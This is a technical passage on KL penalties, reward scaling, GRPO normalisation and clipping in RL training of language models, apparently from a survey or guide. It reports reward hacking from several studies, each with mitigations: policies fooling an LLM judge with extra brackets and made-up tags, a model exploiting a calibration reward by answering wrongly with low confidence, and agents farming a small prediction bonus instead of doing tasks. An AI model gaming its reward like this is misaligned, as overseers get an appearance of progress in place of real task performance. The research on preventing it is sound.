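A direct test compares a penalised run with the best checkpoint of an unpenalised one. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) came close to this in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, using AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions. They stopped every run early, based on its win rate during training, and used GPT-4.1 Nano to compare the final answers with reference answers.

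| Method | Win rate, 0.5B model | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The KL penalty helped at every size, by four to nine percentage points. The unpenalised runs had also stopped early, so in these experiments β did more than end training sooner. The comparison slightly favours the penalty, because the researchers tuned β but had no equivalent setting to tune in the unpenalised runs.

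Gradient regularisation replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the squared size of the policy's gradient, which steers training towards regions where small changes to the weights barely change the reward. Ackermann and colleagues argue that hacked rewards often form sharp peaks, which this penalty avoids. Their proof assumes continuous actions, whereas a language model's tokens are discrete. They also acknowledge that the method could favour a broad region where the reward is wrong.

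The same researchers also tested whether a lower β can replace reference resets, in which training periodically makes the current policy the new reference. By the optimum formula, the optimal policy for the first stage is proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). The second stage uses that policy as its reference, so its optimal policy is proportional to π_ref exp(2r/β). After i stages, the exact optimum is the same as for a single stage with a coefficient of β/i.

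In practice, when Ackermann and colleagues trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, to summarise Reddit posts, GRPO with a tuned β reached a win rate of 62%. Resets raised it to 78%, which no value of β matched. Resets also helped two of the three other models, by 8 and 16 points, and made almost no difference for the third. The gold reward therefore depends on the route to the optimum as well as the KL distance.

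*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) provides further evidence for this. Its method, SignCert-PO, calculates how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to flip the sign of an answer's advantage, and with it the direction of the update. It gives less weight to answers whose signs flip easily and reverses the update for the most fragile ones.

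Ono and colleagues tested three values of β on the same summarising task with Pythia 1B. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO, a variant of GRPO that doesn't divide advantages by the group's standard deviation. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better than Dr.GRPO. At 0.01, it won 60% of comparisons with human summaries, against 21% for Dr.GRPO and 16% for the model before RL. Dr.GRPO's gold reward peaked at a KL distance near 100 and then fell, but stopping at the peak would still have left it below SignCert-PO.

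A β above 0.01 might have prevented the decline, since the highest β in the sweep was also the best reported one for Dr.GRPO. Ackermann and colleagues got their 62% with the same language model, kind of summaries and gold reward model. Other details of the two studies may differ, but the contrast suggests that part of SignCert-PO's advantage came from a β that was too low for the baseline. With Qwen2.5 1.5B, a slightly larger model, SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO had nearly equal win rates.

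### A penalty that pulls back

Çağatan and Akgün compared the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, which needs no reference policy. They trained Pythia models of three sizes to summarise posts, using an algorithm without a value network. In one group of runs they subtracted β log(π/π_ref) from the reward, and in the other they subtracted a multiple of log π divided by the answer's length.

With a learning rate of 0.000001, KL-penalised training remained stable, but runs with an entropy bonus quickly began to hack the reward, whatever the size of the bonus. At 2.8 billion parameters, the entropy-bonus runs still failed at a learning rate 20 times lower. Tightening PPO's clip range to 0.0001 didn't prevent this either.

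According to Çağatan and Akgün, the KL penalty pulls the policy back toward the reference because it grows as the policy moves away. An entropy bonus has no such effect, because it rewards the policy more for answers to which it assigns low probability, including nonsense. The KL distance between successive policies kept increasing in the runs with an entropy bonus but stayed bounded in those with a KL penalty.

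They ran only one seed per configuration, and the comparison doesn't show whether an entropy run stopped at its best point would have done as well. It does suggest that the learning rate and β need to be tuned together, because a learning rate that would otherwise ruin the run can be safe with a suitable β.

### How far a reward model can be trusted

Gao and colleagues found that more preference data allows the policy to move further from the reference, but no simple formula fitted their results. Proxy reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

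Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose such a formula. They model the task as choosing among many answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, using M noisy comparisons. If a fraction p of all possible answers is relevant to a given prompt and the KL distance is at most K, the average gain in true reward can't exceed

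$$\sigma \sqrt{2 \min\left\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\right\}}.$$

Once K exceeds the logarithm, the data limits the gain, so extra KL distance adds only risk. The logarithm grows slowly. It is 7.6 when pM is 1,000 and 9.9 with ten times as much data, which increases the useful KL distance by only 2.3 and the maximum gain by 14%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxy models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a policy with PPO or GRPO, which typically use much more KL distance for the same gain. The result supports loosening the KL limit slowly as data grows, but its KL values don't transfer directly to RL. The formula also predicts that performance plateaus, so it can't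 replace Gao and colleagues' curve for estimating the damage from too much KL distance.

Collecting comparisons during training may be a better use of new labels. Under Gao and colleagues' curve, retraining the reward model on fresh answers at k equally spaced points would add b d log k to the gold reward. In the worked example, two rounds instead of one would raise the gold reward at d = 9 from 1.1 to 3.6. This extrapolation assumes that a and b stay the same in each round, which Gao and colleagues did not test.

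A larger reward model can also make the penalty unnecessary. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Nemotron-Cascade*, Nvidia's report on a family of reasoning models, found that RLHF with a reward model of 7 billion parameters often collapsed early. They used three stabilisers:

- A KL penalty in the loss, with β = 0.001.
- A loss averaged within each answer before averaging across answers, which reduces the influence of long answers.
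- Reward shaping, which squeezes extreme rewards into a fixed range.

With only the KL penalty, the best checkpoint before collapse was at step 350. Averaging within each answer moved it to step 550, and adding reward shaping moved it to step 950. The score on ArenaHard, a test of general helpfulness, rose from 46.6 to 50.8. All three runs used the same KL coefficient, β, so the improvement came from the averaging and reward shaping. Wang and colleagues say adding the penalty also helps when a run collapses early, but these figures don't measure its effect.

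With a 72-billion-parameter reward model, training was stable without any of the stabilisers. The best ArenaHard score was 91.0 without them and 90.0 with all three. These runs trained a different policy from the runs with the small reward model, so the two sets of scores aren't comparable. But in a separate experiment on a single policy, the smallest reward model encouraged longer answers, while the largest kept answer length much more stable and gave better results. When a run needs a high β to stay stable, improving the reward model may help more than tuning the penalty.

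### When the penalty only delays collapse

The KL penalty can't fix a reward whose optimum is a bad policy. In *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write programs, using its own confidence as the reward. With all four measures of confidence they tried, accuracy rose at first and then fell, and the model became as confident in its wrong programs as in its right ones.

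The table shows answer length and accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. At the start of training, answers averaged about 7,300 tokens.

| Measure of confidence | Final accuracy, β = 0 | Final accuracy, β = 0.005 | Final length, β = 0 | Final length, β = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certainty | 9.3% | 13.0% | 607 | 1,460 |
| Token entropy | 13.9% | 12.7% | 8,100 | 1,038 |
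| Trajectory entropy | 13.9% | 14.2% | 8,000 | 1,170 |
| Probability gap | 13.3% | 14.1% | 8,180 | 1,170 |

For self-certainty, the penalty slowed the collapse, though the table exaggerates the benefit because the penalised run ended at step 80 and the other at step 200. With the other three measures, the penalty changed the form of the collapse, and answers shrank to about a seventh of their original length instead of growing to the maximum length. Accuracy still ended below its peak of 15% to 16% in every penalised run.

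Jin and colleagues tested only one positive value of β on this model, and it was small. A much larger value would presumably have kept the answers long, since a high enough β stops the policy from changing, but it would also have prevented most of the learning. Training on real test cases with no KL penalty reached 15.4% without such a collapse.

### Penalty in the reward or in the loss

PPO usually subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, so the penalty enters the advantages as a constant and no gradient flows through it. GRPO adds the penalty to the loss and differentiates it directly.

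The placement of the KL penalty affects which penalties influence each token's update. If the penalty is part of a per-token reward, a token's return includes the penalties on all later tokens, so training can discourage an opening that leads to an unusual continuation. If the penalty is in the loss instead, each token's gradient reflects only its own penalty. The placement also changes how β trades off against the scale of the reward, which the next section covers.

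Computing the KL distance exactly would require summing over every possible answer, so software estimates it from the sampled tokens. The three common estimates are −log u, (log u)²/2, and u − 1 − log u, where u = π_ref/π. For example, if only two tokens are possible, and the reference gives each a probability of 0.5 while the current policy gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the true KL distance is 0.37.

| Estimate | First token | Second token | Average over samples |
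|---|---|---|---|
| −log u | 0.59 | −1.61 | 0.37 |
| ½(log u)² | 0.17 | 1.30 | 0.28 |
| u − 1 − log u | 0.14 | 2.39 | 0.37 |

The estimate −log u is unbiased but can be negative for a single token. The estimate ½(log u)² is never negative but is biased. GRPO uses u − 1 − log u, which is unbiased, never negative, and less noisy than −log u when the two policies are close.

An estimate with the right average can still have the wrong gradient when it is part of the loss. The correct gradient of the KL distance weights each sampled token by log(π/π_ref). Differentiating the three estimates directly gives different results:

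- For −log u, every token has a weight of 1. These gradients cancel out on average, so the penalty adds noise and doesn't restrain the policy.
- For ½(log u)², the weight is log(π/π_ref), which is correct even though the estimate itself is biased.
- For u − 1 − log u, the weight is 1 − u. This is the gradient of the KL distance in the opposite direction, from the reference to the policy.

In the third case, which matters for reward hacking, the policy has raised a token's probability from 0.006 to 0.9. The correct weight is 5, but 1 − u is only 0.99 and can never exceed 1, however likely the token becomes. The penalty is much stronger on tokens that the policy has made far less likely, where u is large. GRPO's penalty may therefore be better at preserving the reference policy's variety than at suppressing a new exploit. These calculations assume that the samples come from the current policy,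 so stale data adds further error. Measuring the effect on reward hacking would require experiments that change only the estimate or its placement.

When the penalty is in the reward, −log u works correctly because the policy gradient multiplies it by the gradient of the log probability. A value of β is therefore meaningful only if the placement of the penalty and the KL estimate are also specified.

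### Why many recipes for checked tasks drop the penalty

The KL penalty protects against a reward model that becomes less accurate as the policy changes. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution is just as accurate on unfamiliar text. With such a program, the penalty still slows learning and requires a frozen copy of the model. Ackermann and colleagues list GLM-4.5 and Olmo among the recent recipes that omit the penalty, and Kimi as keeping it for stability.

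They also tested the difference on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. In half the runs, a rule checked the answer and its format, while in the other half a small language model, given the true answer, judged correctness. The table gives accuracy on test problems.

| Reward | Model | Before RL | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.5B | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
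| Rule | 1.5B | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Judge | 0.5B | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| Judge | 1.5B | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

When the reward came from the rule, the KL penalty lowered the smaller model's accuracy by eight points over three seeds and made little difference to the larger one. When the reward came from the judge, the larger model lost nearly all its ability if trained without the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues saw policies fool the judge with extra brackets and made-up tags. A KL penalty of suitable strength raised accuracy from 1.9% to 55.5%. The source of the reward is a better guide to whether a run needs the penalty than the subject of the questions.

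Models can also exploit rule-based rewards. Under one calibration rule that Tan and colleagues tested, a model could get almost the maximum reward by answering wrongly with low confidence. On GSM8K, unregularised training overemphasised the easy reward for correct formatting. On a harder mathematics dataset, accuracy on the hardest fifth of the questions rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest questions held steady. Gradient regularisation prevented both problems. The results for the smaller model suggest that using a KL penalty to address them can have serious drawbacks.

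### Choosing β by gold reward and failure rate

A good β gives a high gold reward without making runs likely to fail. The studies above mostly report average rewards or win rates from three seeds or fewer, which is too few to estimate how β changes the failure rate. The following procedure combines their results with the earlier sections' methods for counting failures.

1. Choose a gold measure that is independent of the proxy, such as human ratings or a much stronger reward model. Set aside some prompts for the final test, because choosing β by the gold measure also means optimising against it.
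2. Define failure before training. One possible rule is that a run fails if its final gold reward is below the starting policy's, or if it has lost more than a third of its own peak gain.
3. Train without a penalty for the full planned length, with a few seeds. Save checkpoints often and record the proxy reward, gold reward and KL distance. If the gold reward never falls, β = 0 is a serious candidate.
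4. Otherwise, try values of β on a log scale, such as 0.001, 0.003, 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, with the placement, estimate and reward scale fixed. Include at least two learning rates.
5. Compare each penalised run's final gold reward with the best checkpoint of the unpenalised runs. Pick that checkpoint on one set of prompts and score it on another. If the penalty gives no improvement, early stopping is a reasonable alternative, provided that someone will measure the gold reward in every future run.
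6. Retrain the best two or three configurations on at least ten new seeds each, and report the failures separately from the scores of the surviving runs.

Counting failed runs can change which β is best. Suppose surviving runs have an average gold reward of 1.9 with β = 0.01 and 1.7 with β = 0.03, and failed runs score 0. If the higher β never fails, the lower one has the better average only if it fails in less than about 11% of runs. Ten runs aren't enough to establish that with 95% confidence, which would take 27 runs without a failure. Someone who can do only one large run should usually choose the higher β and accept the slightly lower score.

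β needs checking again whenever the reward model, its training data or the length of the run changes. Gao and colleagues' curve shows how much the best KL distance can change with a better proxy, and a longer run gives the policy more time to find the reward model errors that a low β lets it exploit. If there isn't enough compute to repeat full-length runs, a few should still continue well past the planned end. Until the gold reward starts to fall, a β that only delays reward hacking looks the same as one that prevents it.

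## Scaling and shaping the reward

The right β depends on how large the rewards are. Multiplying every reward by 10 turns the KL-penalised objective into

$$10\,\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL} = 10\left(\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\beta}{10}\,\mathrm{KL}\right).$$

Multiplying the rewards by 10 has the same effect on the optimal policy as dividing β by 10, because the two objectives differ only by a constant factor of 10, and that factor doesn't affect which policy is best. At the optimum, if two answers are equally likely under the reference policy, the odds favoring the higher-reward answer are exp(gap/β), where the gap is the difference in their rewards. With a gap of 1, the odds are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1 and 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1. Keeping β at 1 and raising the gap to 10 also gives 22,000 to 1.

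A β copied from another project is meaningful only if the spread of that project's rewards is also known. A reward model whose scores have a standard deviation of 2 needs a β of 0.1 to get the same balance between reward and KL penalty as one with a standard deviation of 0.5 and a β of 0.025.

In PPO, the reward scale also affects the training of the value function. Rewards ten times larger produce prediction errors up to ten times larger and a squared-error loss up to 100 times larger. Normalising the advantages cancels the scale in the policy's part of the objective but not in the value loss. Many implementations scale down the combined gradient when it exceeds a set size, so if the policy and value function share a network, a large value gradient can shrink the policy's update to almost nothing.

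| Method | Effect of multiplying every reward by 10 |
|---|---|
| PPO with the KL penalty in the reward | Same optimum as a β ten times smaller, and a much larger value loss |
| GRPO | None, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the factor |
| GRPO without that division | Same optimum as a β ten times smaller, and larger policy gradients |

### What GRPO's division does

Suppose one answer in a group of eight is correct and earns a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.125 and the standard deviation 0.33, so the advantages are 2.65 for the correct answer and −0.38 for the rest. They would be the same if the correct answer earned 100, or 0.001. (Programs that use the sample standard deviation get 2.47 and −0.35.)

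The cancellation happens separately for each question, so the strength of the KL penalty varies between questions. Dividing a question's rewards by their standard deviation σ has roughly the same effect as multiplying β by σ for that question. The strength varies little with right-or-wrong rewards, because σ is 0.5 for an even split and 0.33 for one correct answer in eight. It can vary much more with a reward model. If the scores for one question have a standard deviation of 0.01 and the scores for another have a standard deviation of 1, the penalty is 100 times weaker for the first question, relative to the original scores.

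Those small differences in score may be mostly noise. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes this problem in image generation, where reward models often give nearly equal scores to similar images. The division inflates the differences, and the image model learns to exploit them. The effect is most extreme in groups of two. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that only the sign of the difference matters in such groups, so the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the gap was 0.001 or 10.

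### Dropping the division

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, proposed removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation of rewards. They argued that it gives too much weight to questions the model nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong. Their version, Dr. GRPO, also stops dividing each answer's loss by its length, because that penalises long wrong answers less per token than short ones.

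*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the exact effect of dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, when each answer is scored as right or wrong. The update for a question points from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one. Its size is proportional to σ with the division and to σ² without it.

| Correct answers out of 8 | Relative update with division | Relative update without division |
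|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.43 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

A group's total update is largest when its answers are evenly split between right and wrong, and the division narrows the gap without changing that. A question with one correct answer in eight gets 66% as large an update as an evenly split one, compared with 44% without the division. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' guide, says the division makes the formula respond most strongly to questions whose answers are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. That is true of the one rare answer in such a group, but not of the group as a whole.

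Whether this is a flaw depends on the aim of training. Without the division, training maximises the average success rate p. With the division and large groups, it maximises the average of 2 arcsin √p. A one-percentage-point improvement then counts about 2.3 times as much on a question with a 5% success rate as on one with 50%. Bay and Yearick also simulated training on 6,000 questions, each represented by a single adjustable number. GRPO improved the hardest questions, while Dr. GRPO stalled on them.

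For hard questions, groups with no signal at all are probably a bigger problem than the factor 1/σ. If the model has a 5% chance of getting a question right, all eight answers in a group are wrong 66% of the time. Using recorded success rates for 215,608 mathematics problems, Bay and Yearick estimated that in 44% of groups of eight, the answers would be all right or all wrong. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) measured both effects in training. The factor 1/σ was only about 17% larger for the hardest questions than for easy ones, but each hard question produced a usable update only 2.1 times per run on average, compared with 5.3 times for an easy one.

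With right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division seems to change results little. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on school mathematics for 80 steps. Dr. GRPO, which omits the division, scored 52.9% and 54.4% with two seeds, and one standard run scored 52.6%. Dr. GRPO's average lead was smaller than the difference between its two seeds. Runs this short can't show whether the division affects collapse. The effect may be larger with other rewards. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to express its uncertainty faithfully, and removing the division raised its average score by 0.06.

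### When a tiny bonus takes over

The division is most dangerous when the main reward is rare and a small extra reward varies from step to step. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained language models on ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks. Completing a task earned 10 points. The models also predicted what they would observe next and earned a reward whenever their predictions became more accurate from one step to the next. These extra rewards could total at most 0.1 per episode, 1% of the reward for completing a task.

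Early in training, though, all the attempts in a group often failed. The 10-point reward was then the same for every attempt, so most of the remaining variation came from the prediction reward. Writing λ for the coefficient of this reward and s for an attempt's prediction score, the standardised advantage is approximately

$$\frac{\lambda s_i - \lambda \bar{s}}{\lambda \sigma_s} = \frac{s_i - \bar{s}}{\sigma_s}.$$

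The coefficient no longer affects the size of the advantages. Wang tried 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and the largest advantages were between 7 and 9 in magnitude each time, with no trend. All three runs collapsed, with final success rates of 1% or less. The policies had learned to earn nearly perfect prediction scores by keeping their surroundings predictable.

Removing only the division brought success back to the level of training without the prediction reward, which is good evidence that the division caused the collapse. But the prediction reward never measurably improved on ordinary training with the same normalisation.

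Amplification alone doesn't explain the collapse, because the ordinary runs also had a 0.1 penalty for invalid actions, which the division amplified in the same way, and none collapsed. A small term seems to be dangerous when it keeps varying within groups and the policy can increase it without doing the task. Reducing its coefficient helps only once its variation is no larger than that of the other terms, or than the tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

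### Clipping and compression in classical RL

Atari games are a hard test of how well an algorithm handles different reward scales, because the highest possible scores range from 10 in Surround to 89 million in Video Pinball. The usual solution is to clip each reward to between −1 and 1. This keeps the value targets small but changes the task. For example, an agent choosing between ten 1-point items and one 500-point item will prefer the ten 1-point items.

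DreamerV3 handles varying scales without clipping. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced it, lists several robustness techniques. Sullivan, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, added five of them to PPO:

- Symlog predictions, which train the value network on compressed returns.
- Two-hot encoding, in which the value network predicts probabilities for 255 ranges of return instead of a single number.
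- A penalty that keeps the value network close to a moving average of its own outputs.
- Percentile scaling of the advantages, which Adkins and colleagues also tested.
- A 1% chance of acting at random.

The symlog function is

$$\operatorname{symlog}(x) = \operatorname{sign}(x)\,\ln(|x| + 1).$$

The compression turns 10 into 2.4 and 89 million into 18.3. The program reverses it before computing advantages, so a 500-point item still counts for more than ten 1-point items.

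Sullivan and colleagues tested PPO on 57 Atari games with three seeds each. Without reward clipping, the five techniques together recovered most of the performance that clipping provides, and symlog predictions helped by far the most. The techniques didn't improve performance when rewards were clipped. On 35 simulated control tasks, where returns always lie between 0 and 1,000, PPO did slightly better without the techniques. Similarly, Adkins and colleagues found that compression didn't help on five robots with similar reward scales.

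Clipping is thus a strong baseline when the relative sizes of rewards matter little, and symlog is a good alternative when they do. But Sullivan and colleagues compared median scores across games, so their results don't show how either method changes the chance that a run fails.

Unlike GRPO, percentile scaling also avoids magnifying small differences, because it divides only when the gap between high and low returns is greater than 1. The DreamerV3 paper warns that dividing by a running standard deviation would amplify noise when rewards are rare, which is similar to what happened on ALFWorld.

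### Unbounded reward models

A reward model's training doesn't limit how high its scores can go. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I*, Zheng, Dou and colleagues (2023) tested several remedies while training a 7-billion-parameter model with PPO. Dividing the rewards by a running standard deviation made no visible difference, although similar scaling had helped in Engstrom and colleagues' experiments with simulated robots. This is unsurprising if the problem is reward hacking, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change how the answers rank.

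Subtracting the mean from the reward scores, dividing by the standard deviation and clipping at ±0.3 steadied training for a while. But the KL distance and other warning signs kept rising, which Zheng and colleagues took to mean that longer training would still collapse. Only a penalty on KL distance or entropy gave lasting stability. The ±0.3 limit is also so tight that, if the scores follow a bell curve, about three quarters of the answers get either the highest or the lowest allowed score. The policy therefore learns little about which good answers are best.

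Dividing the scores by their running standard deviation can also change the strength of the KL penalty during training. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.5 as the answers become more alike, the effect is the same as keeping the scale fixed and cutting β to a quarter. The penalty therefore weakens just as the policy moves further from the reference. Fixing the scale before training avoids this.

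Wang and colleagues at Nvidia shaped the reward with a smoother limit, which helped delay collapse with their 7-billion-parameter reward model. They standardised the scores within each group and then applied tanh to keep them between −1 and 1. Suppose eight answers score 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 20. Ordinary standardisation gives the outlier an advantage of 2.51 and the next best answer only 0.15. If GRPO standardises the scores again after the tanh step, the advantages become 2.25 and 0.59. The outlier still has the highest advantage, but the differences between the other answers are larger. With right-or-wrong rewards, the second standardisation would undo the tanh step.

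Unbounded scores also make it hard to choose the size of an added penalty. To discourage answers that mixed languages, Wang and colleagues gave them the lowest score in the batch minus 10. This guarantees that they rank last, but one such answer greatly increases its group's standard deviation, which shrinks the differences between the other answers' normalized scores.

### Length penalties and collapse

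Lee and colleagues tested whether penalty size determines if a run collapses. They trained Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics with GRPO for 1,200 steps, using groups of 16 answers. Correct answers earned 1 point plus up to 0.3 for being short. Wrong answers lost up to w points depending on their length. The table shows accuracy and average answer length on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Before training, the model scored 88.8% and used an average of 5,553 tokens per answer.

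| Penalty w | First collapsed checkpoint | Final accuracy | Final length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, one seed | None | 84.4% | 2,255 |
| 0, another seed | Step 600 | 59.6% | 591 |
| 0.01 | Step 600 | 65.8% | 901 |
| 0.05 | Step 800 | 61.8% | 991 |
| 0.10 | Step 1,000 | 66.2% | 1,453 |

All three runs with a positive penalty collapsed, but so did one of the two without it. If the penalty had no effect and four of the five runs were bound to collapse, the survivor would be one of the two without the penalty 40% of the time. The wider comparison gives stronger evidence, because all eight runs with a continuous length penalty on wrong answers collapsed, compared with one of the six without. If the runs were otherwise comparable, that split would occur by chance about 0.3% of the time, but they also differed in other parts of the reward.

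Lee and colleagues blame GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. When all 16 answers are wrong, only length distinguishes them, so w cancels, as the coefficient did on ALFWorld. A standardised advantage in a group of 16 can't exceed about 3.9, although they describe the resulting updates as explosive. When some answers are correct, w doesn't cancel, and they argue that it then weakly but steadily favours shorter answers.

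This explanation assumes that longer wrong answers score worse. But by the paper's formula, a wrong answer of length ℓ in these runs lost w(1 − ℓ/L), where L is the maximum length, so shorter wrong answers lost more. If the formula is correct, the bonus for short correct answers is a more likely cause of the collapse. That would fit the table, where runs with larger penalties collapsed later. If the formula is a misprint, the proposed explanation remains plausible. Either way, removing the penalty on wrong answers isn't enough to make a length bonus safe.

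Their own method gives a bonus for shorter answers only when they are correct, starting at 0.02 and shrinking whenever accuracy drops. It kept accuracy at 88.4% while cutting answer length by 62%. They tested only this small model, so the safe size of the bonus may differ for other models.

### Penalties that teach a model to abstain

A common way to discourage made-up answers is to give 1 point for a correct answer, −k for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. If q is the chance of being right, the average score for answering is q − k(1 − q). Answering therefore scores better on average than declining only if q is above k/(1 + k), which is 50% for k = 1 and 82% for k = 4.5.

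Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that RL can instead teach a model to decline everything, including questions it would get right. Suppose the model answers with probability p, controlled by a number v that starts at v₀. For one question, the gradient of the objective with respect to v is

$$p(1-p)\left[\,q - k(1-q) - \beta(v - v_0)\right].$$

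If answering every question loses points on average, the first updates make the model less willing to answer in general, because all questions share the same network. As the probability of answering, p, approaches zero, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks both the reward gradient that could restore the good answers and the gradient of the KL penalty. With a KL coefficient of β = 0.01, Che and colleagues estimate that the reward and the KL penalty balance only when p is around 10⁻¹³. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from a negative value towards zero, so the training curve appears to improve.

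GRPO adds another problem once answers become rare. If one answer in a group of eight is wrong and the other seven decline, the wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65 regardless of k, while a lone correct answer gets +2.65. The penalty therefore acts as if k were 1, and the threshold for answering moves to 50%. With k = 4.5, GRPO then encourages answers with a 50% to 82% chance of being right, although declining has a higher expected score.

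The paper's evidence comes from several kinds of work:

| Kind of evidence | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Proof | Collapse and its speed in a simplified model of the decision to answer, under stated conditions |
| Exact calculation | GRPO's effective penalty of 1 when answers are rare |
| Simulation | With k = 4.5, a policy that should answer 47% of questions ends up answering none |
| Training a four-parameter decision layer on a frozen language model | The predicted differences between GRPO and methods that don't divide by the standard deviation |
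| Training whole language models | Collapse of the willingness to answer, without GRPO's division |

In the full training runs, Che and colleagues used the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model and three seeds. They tested the model on 500 questions that it usually answered correctly. Within ten updates, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less with every seed. When they forced the model to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. In control runs without the reward signal from the hard questions, the median stayed at 1.000. The comparison strongly suggests that losses on hard questions taught the model to decline easy ones.

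A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps. It recovered on most of the questions after about 6,000 steps, so the collapse isn't always permanent. The researchers chose a mixture of questions on which answering everything would lose points, and they made the model choose with its first token whether to answer or decline. Refusals in free-form text may behave differently.

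Their remedy is to make the model answer every question during training and report its confidence, and to withhold low-confidence answers only after training. Scoring confidence by squared error alone can reward a model for answering wrongly with low confidence, as happened in Tan and colleagues' experiment. Che and colleagues prove that adding a bonus of more than 1 point for a correct answer removes this incentive. With a bonus of 2 points and three seeds, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy rose from 43% to 69%, and the share of questions it was confident enough to answer rose from 47% to about 80%. The researchers measured confidence by adding a small predictor that reads the model's internal activity, so they haven't shown that the method works when the model states its confidence in words.

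## Setting clip range, learning rate and data staleness for language models

Many recipes for automatically checked tasks drop the KL penalty, leaving the clip range, learning rate and data staleness to keep the policy from changing too fast. These settings interact because the learning rate and staleness determine how far probability ratios move from 1, and the clip range determines which tokens with shifted ratios still contribute to the update.

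### Why rare tokens rise slowly

The clip range limits the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one, so it allows much smaller absolute changes for rare tokens than for common ones. With ε = 0.2, if a token has a positive advantage and an old probability of 0.01, clipping removes the gradient that raises its probability once it passes 0.012. For a token with an old probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which no probability can reach, so clipping never restricts its increase.

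The probability of a rare token that keeps appearing in correct answers can still rise over many batches. If every batch raises it exactly to the clipping limit, it takes 22 batches to go from 0.01 to 0.5. Meanwhile, the probabilities of common tokens rise freely, and because probabilities add up to 1, these gains reduce the probabilities of rare tokens and lower the policy's entropy.

*DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, raises the upper limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28, a change called Clip-Higher. It leaves the lower limit at 0.8, because a lower one would let updates push rare tokens almost to zero. A token whose probability rises to the upper limit in each batch then climbs from 0.01 to 0.5 in 16 batches instead of 22. The tokens that hit the upper limit had an average probability below 0.2, which fits the explanation that the limit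 holds back unlikely tokens. In the original GRPO runs, entropy fell quickly and the answers within some groups became nearly identical, and Clip-Higher raised the entropy.

Clip-Higher had a small effect on accuracy. The full recipe took a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model from 30% to 50% on the 2024 AIME, but adding Clip-Higher only raised the score from 36% to 38%. On a 30-question competition, a two-point gain could easily be due to variation between training runs. The largest gain, eight points, came from replacing questions whose answers were all right or all wrong.

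### Later evidence on asymmetric clipping

The upper clipping limit lowers entropy, and the lower limit raises it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses random rewards to isolate these effects. Rare tokens probably hit both limits most often, since a small change in a small probability is a large change in its ratio. The upper limit stops some of these tokens from becoming more likely, while the lower limit stops some from becoming less likely. Tightening the lower limit is therefore an alternative to loosening the upper one when entropy is too low.

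A sweep in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) suggests that the lower clipping limit can affect entropy more than the upper one. Entropy rose throughout training with a lower limit of 0.9, but dropped quickly to nearly zero with the standard 0.8 or anything looser. Raising the upper limit did not prevent an early fall in entropy but led to a rebound later. Accuracy suffered both when entropy collapsed and when it grew too large.

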